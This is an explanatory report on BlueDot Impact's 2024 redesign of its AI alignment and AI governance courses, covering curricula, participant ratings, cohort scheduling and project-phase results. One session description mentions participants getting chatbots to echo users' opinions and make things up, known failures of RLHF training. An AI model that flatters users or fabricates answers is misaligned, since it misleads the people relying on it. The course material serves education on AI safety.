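# BlueDot Impact's 2024 Redesign of Its AI Alignment and AI Governance Courses

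## How AI Safety Fundamentals came to have two courses

BlueDot Impact is a British non-profit that runs part-time online courses for people who want to work on the risks of new technologies. Its main programme, AI Safety Fundamentals, covers two subjects. AI alignment is the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and policies that steer how people develop and use AI. In 2024 BlueDot taught the two as standalone courses, with new curricula and a rebuilt project phase. It then published frank reviews of how they went, written mostly for its own staff, though it hoped that people running local versions of the courses would copy what worked and avoid the mistakes.

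Both courses last about twelve weeks and take around five hours a week. BlueDot Impact made them part-time because it expected that the participants it most wanted would already have demanding jobs. In the learning phase, which lasts seven or eight weeks, participants spend two or three hours a week on readings, videos and exercises, including the core resources that everyone should finish before the week's session. They then join a two-hour video discussion, led by a facilitator, with their cohort, a group of about five to eight people who meet weekly. In the project phase, which takes up the remaining four or five weeks, each participant produces a piece of work and, as BlueDot Impact told prospective applicants, checks in with the cohort every week. Each run of a course is called a round and is named by its starting month. Participants don't have to pay. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance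 Course*, the sign-up page for the 2024 governance rounds, put the cost at roughly £600 per person, which philanthropic funding covers.

### The Cambridge years

The programme grew out of a casual reading group in Cambridge, England, that discussed papers on technical AI safety. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the group and later co-founded BlueDot, recalls that many newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not come back, while experienced members had to keep explaining the same basic ideas. Beginners had no obvious place to start. The usual advice in 2020 was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to ask a researcher for a call. The calls took up researchers' time and put off anyone afraid of asking a foolish question.

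In November 2020 Dewi Erwan, another of BlueDot's future founders, discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, and Ngo offered to put together a structured curriculum. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups tried it out between January and March 2021, in two cohorts led by Ngo and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Erwan expected about 50 applications for the second round that summer and got about 260. The organisers took on 168 participants and 28 facilitators for seven weekly discussions, followed by an optional capstone project of about ten hours over four weeks.

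Some of those applicants wanted to study governance. In 2021 they took the first four weeks of the technical course, then a short governance reading list that the organisers had drawn up to replace weeks 5 to 7. A full governance curriculum followed in November 2021. *AI Governance Course*, the post announcing it, argued that the field had no scalable introduction offering breadth, depth, accountability and information about careers. The programme had eight weeks of readings with facilitated discussions and speakers, then a four-week capstone project, at two to four hours a week. Applicants for early 2022 could choose between technical and governance tracks, each with its own curriculum and final project. By the time applications opened for the next technical round, in February 2023, Ngo was calling his part the "alignment curriculum".

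Not everyone in the field welcomed the course. Some had taught themselves from the source material and thought anyone serious could do the same. Bernardi concedes that a person willing to work through the problem from first principles would probably have become a successful researcher anyway, and that there was little sense in teaching large numbers of people who had few places to go next. He replies that even very able people lose time when each has to assemble a syllabus alone, and that they may never find the most important ideas. He adds that the field would need more people at some point, and that a public syllabus lets outsiders see the gaps and criticise what is there. His point about time is the most convincing, since it holds even if the course never finds anyone the field would otherwise have missed.

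The other worry was that a course about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, would also advertise the idea. It might inspire some participants to build AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi considers this caution reasonable for its time, but answers that most applicants expressed a real interest in safety and that everyone had heard of AGI after ChatGPT anyway. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, almost two years after the first round, so the second answer applies only to later rounds. What people write when applying to a safety course is also fairly weak evidence of what they will go on to do. Bernardi concedes that his replies did not satisfy everybody.

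### BlueDot's first two years

BlueDot was founded in August 2022, when the team behind the courses spun out of Cambridge Effective Altruism, the local group that had run them. Its first alignment round ran from February to April 2023, with eight weeks of reading and discussion and a four-week capstone project. A twelve-week governance course followed that summer, when BlueDot changed the programme's name from AGI Safety Fundamentals to AI Safety Fundamentals.

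BlueDot's operation was still rather makeshift at the start of 2023. According to its report on that year, it had a static web page, no marketing, and no idea whether participants were doing the readings. It relied on patchy self-reports for attendance, so completion figures from the early years are less reliable. Bernardi puts the average completion rate of BlueDot's courses at about 75%, compared with about 20% for large open online courses. But BlueDot's Adam Jones (2024) estimated in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that only 44% of participants in the early 2023 alignment round attended the last session of the learning phase. The two figures may measure different things, and neither is based on good records.

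By the end of 2023 BlueDot had redesigned the alignment course, designed new courses on governance and pandemics, and built the software to run them. At the start of the year a member of staff needed five to ten minutes to move one participant to another cohort; by the end a tool did it automatically. Jones (2024), in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, counted 1,052 switching requests in a single round, of which 15% still needed staff help. At the old pace, handling all of them would have taken about 90 to 175 hours of staff time. BlueDot estimated that it could now launch a course every month instead of every four or five months, with the same number of staff. Running two courses on overlapping calendars would have been hard without the software, which probably did as much to make it possible as the new curricula did.

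### What was new in 2024

Participants first took the redesigned alignment course in March 2024. BlueDot had counted the new curriculum among its achievements of 2023, but no alignment round had run since early that year, so the March round was its first full test. Further alignment rounds followed in June and October, with governance rounds scheduled for April and August. BlueDot began hiring teaching fellows, paid facilitators on short contracts who each took five to ten cohorts. The alignment course also got its own page on the programme's website. One person who applied before this change told BlueDot it had felt like applying "in the dark". Participants now also had published guidance and prizes for the project phase.

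By then, separate curricula, facilitated cohorts and capstone projects were all over two years old. In a short history written in 2025, BlueDot Impact recalled founding the organisation to run alignment courses and having expanded into governance and biosecurity "by late 2024". That is strictly true, but the expansion into governance began more than a year earlier. BlueDot had opened applications for a governance course in June 2023, and the same team had released a governance curriculum in 2021.

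Projects have a similar muddle. AI Safety Fundamentals' *How to do an excellent AI alignment project*, a guide for participants in 2024, described the previous alignment round as the first course the team had ever tried projects with. But participants had submitted capstone projects in the summer of 2021, and the organisers had published some of them. The likeliest explanation is that the guide meant BlueDot's first attempt as an organisation, or its first organised "project sprint". Even on that reading the early 2023 version left little to build on: BlueDot later called it "totally unstructured and not helpful". (The guide dates that round to March 2023 and other BlueDot documents to February; they mean the same one.)

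The two courses still overlapped in subject. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, a set of course notes, lists governance as the default topic for the seventh week of the early 2023 alignment course, with agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to be an agent, as the alternative. The June 2024 alignment course still had a governance session, according to Jones's (2024) *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment project prize categories* lists a £200 prize for the best governance project in the March 2024 alignment round, twice the prize for the best project on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. The governance course, in turn, included an overview of the alignment problem.

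### Why separate courses

BlueDot does not seem to have announced or defended a split in 2024. BlueDot Impact's *Blog* lists 27 posts between March and October of that year, and none of their titles concerns separating alignment from governance. The closest is a September proposal for modular courses, which would have divided the material further. The reasons below are therefore pieced together from sign-up pages, application advice, reviews and Bernardi's recollections, and BlueDot may never have listed them together.

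The most obvious reason is that the courses were for different people. From 2021 the technical track sought mathematicians and computer scientists who were considering research, while the governance track sought people considering careers in policy and was open to a wider range of academic backgrounds. By 2024 the governance course was aimed at policymakers, policy researchers and technical people who wanted to apply their skills to policy. Organisers grouped governance participants by policy experience and alignment participants by machine learning experience. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) notes that selectors gave weight to writing skill in governance applicants, on the advice of experts in the field. They had not been doing so for alignment applicants.

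This reflects a limit on what a short course can teach. Bernardi's lesson from the reading group was that a space for everyone serves no one, and that organisers can be exclusive if they point other people somewhere suitable. His example was a room that mixed beginners and experts, so it does not by itself show that the two subjects need separate courses. His remarks on skills come closer to showing this. Five hours a week for eight weeks is not enough to teach anyone machine learning, or the international relations that some governance work requires, and an undergraduate who lacks the necessary skills will not gain them from the course. If a course can only add context to skills that people already have, its designers have to decide which skills participants should bring.

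Applications offer some further support. In an article on a governance round, BlueDot Impact reported that 32% of the applicants it rejected had misunderstood what the course was for. Its *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* gave a figure of 35% for the June 2024 alignment round. Both articles and the governance sign-up page directed people who wanted the other subject to the other course. But the percentages also include people neither course was meant for, such as bank lawyers worried about complying with the EU's AI Act and engineers who wanted to make a shopping recommender less biased. BlueDot did not publish how many of the misdirected applicants belonged in its other course.

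After the March 2024 round, Jones considered dividing the alignment course again, this time by technical skill. Participants who gave a resource a very low rating complained about as often that it was too easy as that it was too hard. Jones took this as a sign that the level was about right, and BlueDot kept the course whole. The even split could just as well have come from two groups who needed different material, but there were few such ratings, and most participants were happy with the readings.

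### Research on learning

BlueDot said it had based all the 2023 designs on findings from the science of learning. Bernardi's advice to other course designers suggests which ones. He recommends stating learning objectives for each class and explaining how each reading serves them. He advises setting tasks that suit what learners are ready for, which he judges with Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of mental work from recalling facts up to evaluating and creating. He also recommends that participants practise in class the skills they came to learn and get feedback, ideally from an expert.

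In 2021 the exercises were mostly long reflection questions, and most participants skipped them or got little from them because facilitators did not bring them up in the discussion. By 2024 the sessions depended on the exercises. In an activity called teach-swap-explain, each participant researches a different topic beforehand, explains it to a partner from the cohort, and then joins a discussion of the topics with the whole group. Participants in the March 2024 round repeatedly named the activity among their favourites and said it made them do the exercise and explore the material further. It went badly when some of the cohort had prepared poorly.

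Reading before class follows from the same idea. Participants can read a paper alone at their own pace, and two hours with a facilitator and half a dozen peers are better spent arguing about it. In mid-2024, BlueDot Impact described its sessions as sets of fixed activities based on readings and exercises that participants had done independently. For the June round, Jones added comprehension questions that participants could mark themselves to every session of the learning phase, and people who had wanted quizzes liked them.

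The website, the software and the choice of readings changed at about the same time as the teaching methods, and there was no controlled test, so nobody can tell how much of any improvement came from the teaching methods. The recommended learning objectives also proved hard to write. After the June 2024 round, Jones judged that the alignment course's second session, which was meant to explain what alignment is, met its objectives poorly and that the objectives themselves were not very clear.

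## Deciding what each course teaches

BlueDot's March 2024 alignment course spent less time than its predecessor on theories of how advanced AI could go wrong, and more on methods researchers were already using on existing systems. The governance course also changed, but its 2024 rounds are much less well documented.

### The alignment curriculum

In early 2023, according to *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, participants could begin with an optional week on machine learning, and then spent three weeks on the problem itself. They read about AGI, about reward misspecification, which means giving a system a goal that fails to capture what people want, and about goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns some other goal that happened to fit its training. Two weeks dealt with scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily judge for themselves.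 The 2024 rounds divided the time differently:

| Week or session | Early 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Machine learning (optional) | Machine learning; icebreaker | Icebreaker only |
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | AI and the years ahead | AI and the years ahead |
| 2 | Reward misspecification | What is AI safety? | What is AI alignment? |
| 3 | Goal misgeneralisation | Learning from human or AI feedback | Learning from human or AI feedback |
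| 4 | Scalable oversight: splitting up tasks | Scalable oversight | Scalable oversight |
| 5 | Scalable oversight: adversarial techniques | Mechanistic interpretability | Robustness, unlearning and control |
| 6 | Interpretability | Technical governance | Mechanistic interpretability |
| 7 | Governance or agent foundations | Projects and careers | Governance |
| 8 | – | – | Projects and careers |

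In March 2024, facilitators worked from BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan*. In session 1, participants discussed cases where complicated software had failed and what similar failures would mean in a world that relied on AI for most jobs. They then role-played learning that a secretive company would release a powerful new AI system within 24 hours. In session 2, they voted on common claims about AI safety, such as whether good AIs would protect people from bad ones. They also sorted cases of AI misbehaviour into outer misalignment, where developers set the wrong goal, and inner misalignment, where the system fails to learn the goal they set.

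Session 3 was about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Participants planned an assistant that would follow Wikipedia's 50,000-word style guide, then considered what to do if no human rater knew the guide well. One option is constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. Participants also tried to get real chatbots to show known problems with RLHF, such as echoing the user's opinions or making things up. BlueDot had reproduced eight of the ten problems on its list with ChatGPT 3.5.

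RLHF works poorly when people can't tell good answers from bad ones, so session 4 covered scalable oversight. Participants looked for ways to improve debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Session 5 covered mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's reasoning from its internal parts. BlueDot included it because even good feedback can't show whether a model is aligned or is only behaving as its raters like. Session 6 covered policies that have a technical side, such as an international treaty for tracking AI chips.

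This order is easier to follow than the 2023 one because sessions 4 and 5 each start from a weakness in the methods taught before them. However, session 2 had to cover in one week the ways of going wrong that had taken two weeks in 2023.

BlueDot Impact made two main changes to the topics for June. The first was to drop "week 0", the introduction to machine learning. It had readings and exercises but no discussion. Participants were supposed to finish it in the same week as the icebreaker session where they met their cohort, and they confused the two. BlueDot also thought week 0 set a bad precedent, since every later set of readings led to a discussion. BlueDot moved the essential material into session 1, made some of the rest optional, and moved some of session 1's material into session 2.

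The second change was a new session on adversarial robustness, machine unlearning and AI control. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it misbehave. Machine unlearning means removing knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, from a model after training. AI control covers measures meant to keep people safe even if a model is misaligned. The March course had not covered robustness or unlearning, although researchers were actively working on both and participants had asked about them. Control had been in the governance session, but BlueDot thought it was a little out of place there, and it took time from policy. The new session also brought the course to eight sessions, the usual number for BlueDot's courses, though BlueDot later suspected that the extra length had reduced attendance somewhat.

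Every resource in the new session had an average rating above 4 out of 5. Participants found control the least relevant of the three topics, and after the round BlueDot Impact considered cutting it. Nothing later in the course built on it, there were few good readings, and people could learn it afterwards fairly easily.

### The governance curriculum

The fullest record of the governance course comes from the round before the redesign. Reynolds's *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* lists eight weeks, each with 60 to 100 minutes of reading. Participants began with machine learning, catastrophic risks and why making AI safe is hard. The next three weeks covered policy. One was on safety standards and regulation. Another was on non-proliferation (keeping dangerous AI from spreading), with readings on controlling the supply of computing power. The third was on international agreements, including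 how inspectors could verify limits on training by monitoring chips. Participants then read a mix of proposals, including OpenAI's charter and an essay on slowing AI down, and finished with careers.

Reynolds credits about a quarter of the 40 or so core readings to BlueDot itself, including primers on AI chips and on safety standards. For the alignment course, BlueDot also wrote its own introduction to scalable oversight because it thought there was no good alternative.

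The best evidence for the 2024 course is a proposal BlueDot Impact published that September, which refers to parts of the existing course. By then the second session covered the benefits of AI and the third covered its risks. Participants imagined what a good future with AI might look like before they studied present harms and the argument that AI could threaten human existence. Reynolds's list for 2023 has no week on benefits, so BlueDot seems to have added that session later. Four weeks of core governance content followed the introduction. The 2023 list is the best guide to what those weeks contained, but it may be out of date because BlueDot had already changed so much at the start of the course.

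### How participants rated the material

Participants in the March 2024 alignment round rated most of the resources highly. Jones reported that 91% of core resources averaged above 4 out of 5, with a mean of 4.35 from 6,118 ratings. Including optional resources, the mean was 4.27 from 8,400 ratings, which implies an average of a little over 4 for the optional ones. Videos were rated highest, at 4.5. In the end-of-course survey, 63% of responses listed the resources and exercises among the most valuable parts of the course.

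These averages probably make the course look better than it was. People who dropped out stopped rating, so only those content enough to stay rated the later readings. A high rating also shows that someone enjoyed a reading or found it useful, but not whether they understood it.

Most optional readings had only 20 readers or fewer, so Jones concluded that BlueDot should put most of its effort into the core readings. He was not certain, because those 20 might be the most committed people on the course, and others might have read the material without marking it as done.

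The four lowest-rated resources still scored between 3.7 and 3.9. BlueDot removed one of them, an article on the chipmaker Nvidia, and kept looking for a better alternative to another, an introduction to mechanistic interpretability. It had found no substitutes for the other two, which covered getting feedback and trends in computing power.

Mechanistic interpretability was the hardest topic to get right. In March some participants, especially in less technical cohorts, found the readings difficult. The readings covered circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that do a particular job, and superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. BlueDot warned facilitators in its plan that the area confused people. Participants disagreed about the session in June. Its resources got the highest average rating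 in the course, which alone would have given no reason to change it, but it also drew the most complaints in the final survey, and several people suggested spreading it over two weeks.

Session 2 did poorly on both measures. In June it was the only session whose resources averaged 4 or lower, and some facilitators said the course was unclear about its focus on catastrophic risks. BlueDot agreed and mostly blamed this session. It said participants often failed to grasp how serious such risks could be, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot wanted people to work on. The material moved out of session 1 in June may have made things worse, although BlueDot thought session 2 had improved slightly since March.

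BlueDot planned larger changes for October, and there is slight evidence that they helped. In *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024), a set of notes from that December, one participant gave the second week the alternative title "Building a case for why we should be worried!", which is the reaction BlueDot had wanted.

People asked for more technical content in about 6% of survey responses in March. BlueDot added optional technical exercises to three sessions, and in June it referred participants to ARENA, a separate course with programming exercises on interpretability. Some still asked for more coding. Optional exercises were a sensible compromise for cohorts of mixed ability, but they were unlikely to satisfy people who wanted a more technical course.

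About 3% of responses in March included complaints that the course was too intense or took longer than the reading estimates, so BlueDot cut core readings from the heaviest sessions. About 1% included complaints about the emphasis on careers, and one person called the careers session "out of touch". BlueDot kept this emphasis because its purpose was to help people into the field, and it had told applicants so. In June some participants and a facilitator said the governance discussions were too centred on the United States, or led people to assume that Russia was a bad actor. The March plan may help explain this, because three of the six policies that participants voted on named the United States. One of those three was a scheme to attract machine learning engineers from Russia, and a fourth policy would have barred China from getting Nvidia's best chips.

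### The theory that BlueDot left out

One facilitator in the June round made the more basic objection that the course's techniques did not help people understand how to address the fundamental problems underlying alignment. BlueDot reported this objection in its review but did not answer it.

The disagreement is partly about whether methods developed for today's neural networks will work on future systems. Jones touched on this in a December 2024 post, partly preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Not Covered*. He wrote that most of the course dealt with fairly empirical research on current kinds of AI, and that it was unclear whether developers would build future systems with similar technology. His post introduced three areas missing from the October 2024 course: agent foundations, shard theory and developmental interpretability. Shard theory holds that a trained system's decisions come from many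 separate influences, each active in certain situations, rather than from one overall goal. Developmental interpretability is the study of how a model's structure changes during training. Jones said these areas were left out because an eight-week part-time course can't cover everything.

The agent foundations week of early 2023 included readings on embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about, and on logical induction, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty about mathematical facts. At least one cohort chose agent foundations over governance. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum was tempted to design a separate course on conceptual alignment, partly because BlueDot had removed the topic. But the commenter thought the removal was reasonable, because slow theoretical work seemed less urgent if powerful AI was coming soon, and because most beginners would not gain much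 from a week on it and might wonder why they were learning it.

The commenter is probably right about agent foundations. The facilitator's objection is harder to dismiss, because a course can explain why alignment is difficult without teaching advanced theory. Session 2 was meant to do this, but BlueDot itself considered it weak. A participant could finish the course with a good grasp of RLHF and debate but only a vague idea of the problem these techniques were meant to solve.

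### The proposal to divide the courses into modules

In September 2024, while designing a new course on AI regulation, Jones realised he was writing the same introductory sessions again for people who had often already taken the governance course. He proposed splitting the courses into separate parts. BlueDot published the idea as "a proposal, not a plan".

By BlueDot's count, each course had four weeks of introduction, four of core content and five of projects, and the two shared almost two-thirds of this. Some people who took both courses complained that the repetition was not engaging, and others hesitated to apply for the second. Staff also had to update similar sessions twice. The figure overstates the repetition, though, because five of the nine shared weeks were for projects, where someone returning could work on something new. Jones also acknowledged that the exact overlap was debatable.

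Under the proposal, newcomers would start with "Introduction to transformative AI", a course of five self-paced sessions that required no application and had no facilitator. The sessions would cover how developers build AI systems, which systems they are building and why, the risks, the benefits, and the main areas of AI safety. Computers, other learners or possibly a language model would mark the assignments. People could then apply for a four-week facilitated course in alignment, governance or a new subject such as regulation. Projects would become a separate course that participants could skip or repeat. The alignment course would lose its governance session, since interested participants could more easily take the governance course.

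Jones expected this to bring in more people. Only about half of those who reached the application form from LinkedIn advertisements applied, and successful applicants could wait up to three months to start. Shorter courses would require a smaller commitment and leave less time for interruptions. BlueDot would also be able to judge borderline applicants by their work in the introduction, and to test new courses with only four weeks of material.

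He acknowledged several risks. Fewer people might go on to do a project. When BlueDot had earlier made projects closer to compulsory, it received more and better ones, although it changed many other things at the same time. Participants in the introduction would lose the benefit of discussion. They could also cheat on the assignments, and if anyone could earn a certificate, BlueDot's certificates might be worth less. He also worried about whether the software could handle ten times as many students.

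The loss of discussion looks like the most serious of these problems. The introduction would have had to explain why AI might be dangerous, which BlueDot was struggling to do even with a facilitator. But the proposal would have given this material five sessions and clearer objectives. BlueDot could have had those benefits and kept the facilitators, an option Jones listed among the open questions.

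### The courses of 2025 and 2026

BlueDot soon tried shorter formats. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track* advertised five-day rounds in January and February 2025, the last of which began on 24 February. Its timetable also included an "Intro to Transformative AI course" in the last week of December 2024. The name matches the proposed first module, although this version ran on fixed dates.

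Later in 2025 BlueDot Impact announced a larger reorganisation, and its explanation did not mention the modular proposal. In December 2024 OpenAI had announced o3, a model whose results in coding, mathematics and reasoning surprised even experts. BlueDot concluded that AI progress had sped up and that its courses were not comprehensive enough for what was coming. It then interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety, whose preferred strategies ranged from central government control over AI training to fully decentralised training combined with a more resilient society.

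BlueDot responded with a plan based on defence in depth, the principle that several independent safeguards are better than one because any of them may fail. The plan described five layers: preventing people from training dangerous models, detecting dangerous capabilities, constraining what AI systems can do, withstanding attacks, and adapting society to advanced AI. Technical safety work belonged mainly to the second and third layers, and governance to all five. The courses would start with a two-hour introduction called Future of AI, followed by four main courses on AGI strategy, governance, technical safety and "defensive engineering", and then specialised courses.

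Not all of this appeared. In *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, Landes listed four main courses in February 2026: AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity. Defensive engineering was not among them.

AGI Strategy is a 25-hour course, open to people of any background, on why organisations are racing to build AGI, what could go wrong and how to help. BlueDot Impact currently recommends taking it before its other AI courses. It therefore serves much of the purpose Jones intended for a shared introduction, but it has facilitators and discussions. Projects are now a separate 30-hour course, as he also suggested. These similarities make it plausible that his suggestions had some influence, but BlueDot's stated reasons were o3 and the interviews.

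Technical AI Safety, the successor to the alignment course, takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, participants need to know the basics of how developers train language models, and those who don't can take a two-hour course first. This brings back the old week 0, but participants finish it before the main course begins, which avoids the confusion of 2024. The course still covers RLHF, scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability, and it now includes more on evaluations, which test what models can do. It also covers AI control, which BlueDot had considered cutting.

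Frontier AI Governance is for people already in policy and technical people considering policy work. The best recent outline comes from AI Safety Montréal, a local group that follows BlueDot's curriculum. Its *Frontier AI Governance course* lists six units for November and December 2026. In the first, participants learn to read the evidence on the most advanced AI, including developers' reports on their own models and independent evaluations, and discuss a case from 2026. In the first week of the 2023 course, participants watched videos on how neural networks learn.

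BlueDot Impact now also makes grants, worth $12.6 million so far, and runs in-person programmes, according to its *About us* page. One programme is an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco, with the next round due to start in February 2027.

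## Running the discussion groups and the project phase

BlueDot had to find meeting times for small groups of busy people before a round could start, then keep those groups going until the projects were finished. In March 2024 this went well until the learning phase ended, when many participants stopped coming.

### Forming cohorts and keeping them going

In the March 2024 alignment round, people confirmed their places by entering the hours they were free. A scheduling tool then grouped people with matching hours and similar experience. Jones reported that 93% of confirmed participants attended their first session. The main problem was that some people offered one-hour blocks for two-hour sessions, so BlueDot changed the form to require longer blocks. A few groups, called lead cohorts, met before the others, which let staff adjust the activities after watching people try them.

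Participants who couldn't make their usual session could switch to another cohort. Staff handled roughly 160 of these requests by hand. Most came from people who couldn't attend any of the sessions the software offered, so staff had to choose between overfilling a cohort and mixing people of very different skill levels. Software faults caused more requests. BlueDot later required people to explain why they needed help, and the number of manual requests fell considerably. Jones acknowledged that some people may have missed their session instead of asking for help.

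Easy switching also made cohorts less stable. One March participant counted only two or three regulars in their group, including themselves. In BlueDot Impact's interviews during the June round, some people said they enjoyed the cohorts they had switched into, while others felt less connected there and hesitated to speak. But only about 2% of responses to the March survey included complaints about other people's attendance, and BlueDot kept the policy. That seems sensible for a course aimed at people with demanding jobs, many of whom would otherwise have missed the week.

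BlueDot was less successful at removing people who had stopped attending. In March it introduced software to remove anyone who missed two sessions in a row, but a bug made it remove some participants wrongly and email others to say they were off the course. Jones found no clear fall in absences, though the bug may have hidden one. The absence records were also crude because, as Jones explained, BlueDot recorded an absence even when someone made up the session with another cohort.

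As cohorts shrank, staff closed the smallest ones and moved the remaining members to others. They usually capped cohorts at eight or nine people, which they found easier in a large round because there were more cohorts to move people into. Some participants and facilitators in the June round found the closures frustrating. In one case BlueDot gave a cohort little warning and no chance to continue, which Jones called "likely a mistake".

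After reviewing recordings of the March sessions, Jones concluded that discussions went better when facilitators asked how to improve a proposal than when they asked only what was wrong with it. Participants interviewed in June liked facilitators who gave them time to think alone, called on quiet members and let good discussions run over a little. However, everyone BlueDot interviewed had completed the learning phase, because the people who dropped out did not reply. The interviews therefore can't show whether these habits would have persuaded any of the dropouts to stay.

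Facilitators still have to deal with people who arrive unprepared. In August 2026 BlueDot Impact published advice from one of its facilitators, who used to let unprepared participants sit in silently. This disrupted the session, and the same people often came unprepared again. The facilitator now reminds everyone two days ahead and asks anyone who hasn't done the work to reschedule, which is only practical if participants can easily switch sessions.

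### The fall in attendance before the projects

Participants in the March round had to bring a project idea to session 7, the last of the learning phase. They then filled in a form about it and ran quick tests to see whether it was workable. AI Safety Fundamentals told them to spend at least four hours a week on the project and to meet weekly for 30 to 60 minutes of mentoring and feedback. It advised them to settle on one narrow piece of work, because earlier participants had spent most of their time planning.

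The table compares this round with the alignment rounds before and after it. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| | Early 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the last learning session | 44% (estimate) | 74% or 71% | 67% |
| Attended the first project session | – | 54% | – |
| Attended the last project session | – | 39% | – |
| Submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
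| Submissions rated high-quality | – | 42% | 56% |
| Participants who submitted a high-quality project | – | 15% | 28% |

In a July 2024 review, Jones reported 74% attendance at the end of the learning phase for the March round. In an October review, Jones gave 71% for the same round without explaining the change. Attendance at the end of the phase therefore fell by either seven or four percentage points between March and June, depending on which figure is correct.

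The last row is the product of the two above it. In March, 36% of participants submitted a project and 42% of those projects were high-quality, so about 15% of participants (0.36 × 0.42) submitted a high-quality project. In June, the share was 28% (0.50 × 0.56). The higher submission rate and better ratings contributed about equally to the increase.

The improvement looks even larger among people who reached the end of the learning phase. For every 100 people at the last learning session, participants submitted about 49 projects in the March round and about 75 in June. The June course lost slightly more people than the March course before the projects began, but far fewer afterwards.

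The March figures may be a little low. Some participants were still submitting projects when Jones wrote the July review, and he expected late submissions to add one to three percentage points, but the October review still gave 36%. The early 2023 figure is a poor baseline because projects in that round were often career-planning exercises, whereas BlueDot later wanted participants to do research.

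### Why BlueDot stopped reshuffling cohorts

BlueDot mainly blamed itself for the fall from 74% to 54% in March. Before the first project session, it had broken up the cohorts and regrouped participants who were working on similar subjects, expecting them to help each other better. But participants had met with their old groups for eight weeks and did not know the new ones, and many also had to change their meeting time. Staff had to arrange the new groups and answer questions from confused participants.

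Several facilitators told BlueDot the reshuffle was a mistake. One said their original cohorts had formed a bond that would have kept people involved, and that the project cohorts were much less engaged. BlueDot had told applicants to the April 2024 governance round, on the *AI Governance Course* page, that they too would be regrouped with people doing similar projects, but it kept their cohorts together. Jones wrote, without giving figures, that early analysis suggested more people had continued into the project phase.

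Reshuffling probably caused only part of the fall in attendance. About 2% of survey responses in March included complaints about the reshuffling. Facilitators also thought many of the suggested projects were too ambitious for beginners, and BlueDot had not made the time commitment clear enough to applicants. Some participants in senior jobs saw no need for a project because they were already doing similar work. Attendance understates how many people were still working on their projects, since some preferred to meet their facilitator one-on-one or to skip sessions and work on their own.

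The certificate rules gave regular attendees little reason to continue to the project phase. In March, participants could earn a certificate by attending almost every learning session, or by attending most of them and submitting a project of at least moderate quality. BlueDot settled these rules late, so they can't have influenced many people's plans. Organisers who want everyone to do a project could require one for the certificate, at the risk of attracting token submissions.

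### What changed in June

For the June round, BlueDot kept participants in the same cohorts throughout and gave them more help with their projects, including one template for proposals and another for writing up results. Participants set goals in each session, reported on their progress, and had clearer instructions for reviewing each other's work. They could also look at successful projects from March, before which BlueDot had no good alignment examples to show.

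BlueDot Impact found that people had been anxious about the project. One feared it had to involve machine learning engineering, though an explanatory article or policy proposal would have been acceptable. Several liked the proposal template and said filling it in had led them to better ideas.

Jones thought these changes had probably improved attendance in the project phase, but was unsure which of them had mattered. The attendance figures can't show which did, because BlueDot made the changes together. It also added a new session in the learning phase and more practice exercises, and revised how it chose applicants. Stable cohorts are the most plausible explanation for the better attendance, since they removed a disruption that people had complained about. The templates and examples seem more likely to have improved the projects. A course organiser copying BlueDot would do best to adopt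 all of these changes, as none requires much time or money.

The disadvantage of keeping cohorts together was that some participants in June found their peers' feedback unhelpful because the others were working in different areas. BlueDot had hoped to solve this problem by reshuffling. Many people valued the project sessions mainly because they had to set a goal each week and report back. If that is the purpose of the sessions, it matters more that participants know each other than that they share the same expertise.

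Some participants and a facilitator thought 20 hours was too little for a substantial project and that a beginner would need longer for several of the ideas BlueDot suggested. Participants with programming problems wanted more technical help. BlueDot also didn't make the submission deadline clear, and later added it to the main course page.

### How BlueDot judged the projects

Judges scored each project against written criteria, then rated its overall quality as low, moderate or high. To be rated high, a project had to be well communicated, novel, useful to others and directly relevant to AI safety. Jones said the team had worked to make these ratings consistent, but had put less effort into this than into its ratings of applicants.

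In earlier rounds, the judges were staff, facilitators and other people BlueDot already knew. In June, BlueDot advertised for judges and tested applicants by having them assess a project. Jones doubted that this saved much time in its first round, but expected it to help later.

The change of judges makes it harder to compare project quality between rounds. If the new judges were more generous, the share rated high-quality would have risen from 42% even if the projects were no better. BlueDot also publicised the judging criteria earlier and more prominently in June, so participants may have become better at meeting them. That could be a real improvement, particularly in how clearly they wrote, but Jones judged that their written communication was only slightly better than in March. BlueDot could have checked the new judges by asking them to rate some March projects without telling them which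 round the projects came from. The rise in submissions is a more reliable result because it does not depend on the judges.

BlueDot also used prizes to encourage certain kinds of work. In March it offered seven categories, and founding an organisation or making something interactive could earn as much as governance work. *October 2024 AI Alignment project prize categories* (Jones, 2024) listed only four, with £200 prizes for both technical research and governance.

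### A randomised test of feedback on proposals

BlueDot Impact ran a controlled test of feedback on project proposals. Participants in the June round submitted a proposal at the start of the project phase, and the central team had time to comment on only about half of them. BlueDot therefore randomly chose half of the proposals submitted before 29 August 2024 to receive comments. Staff commented on 41 proposals and did not comment on 40. They excluded one more because its author had asked for feedback before they had assigned it to a group.

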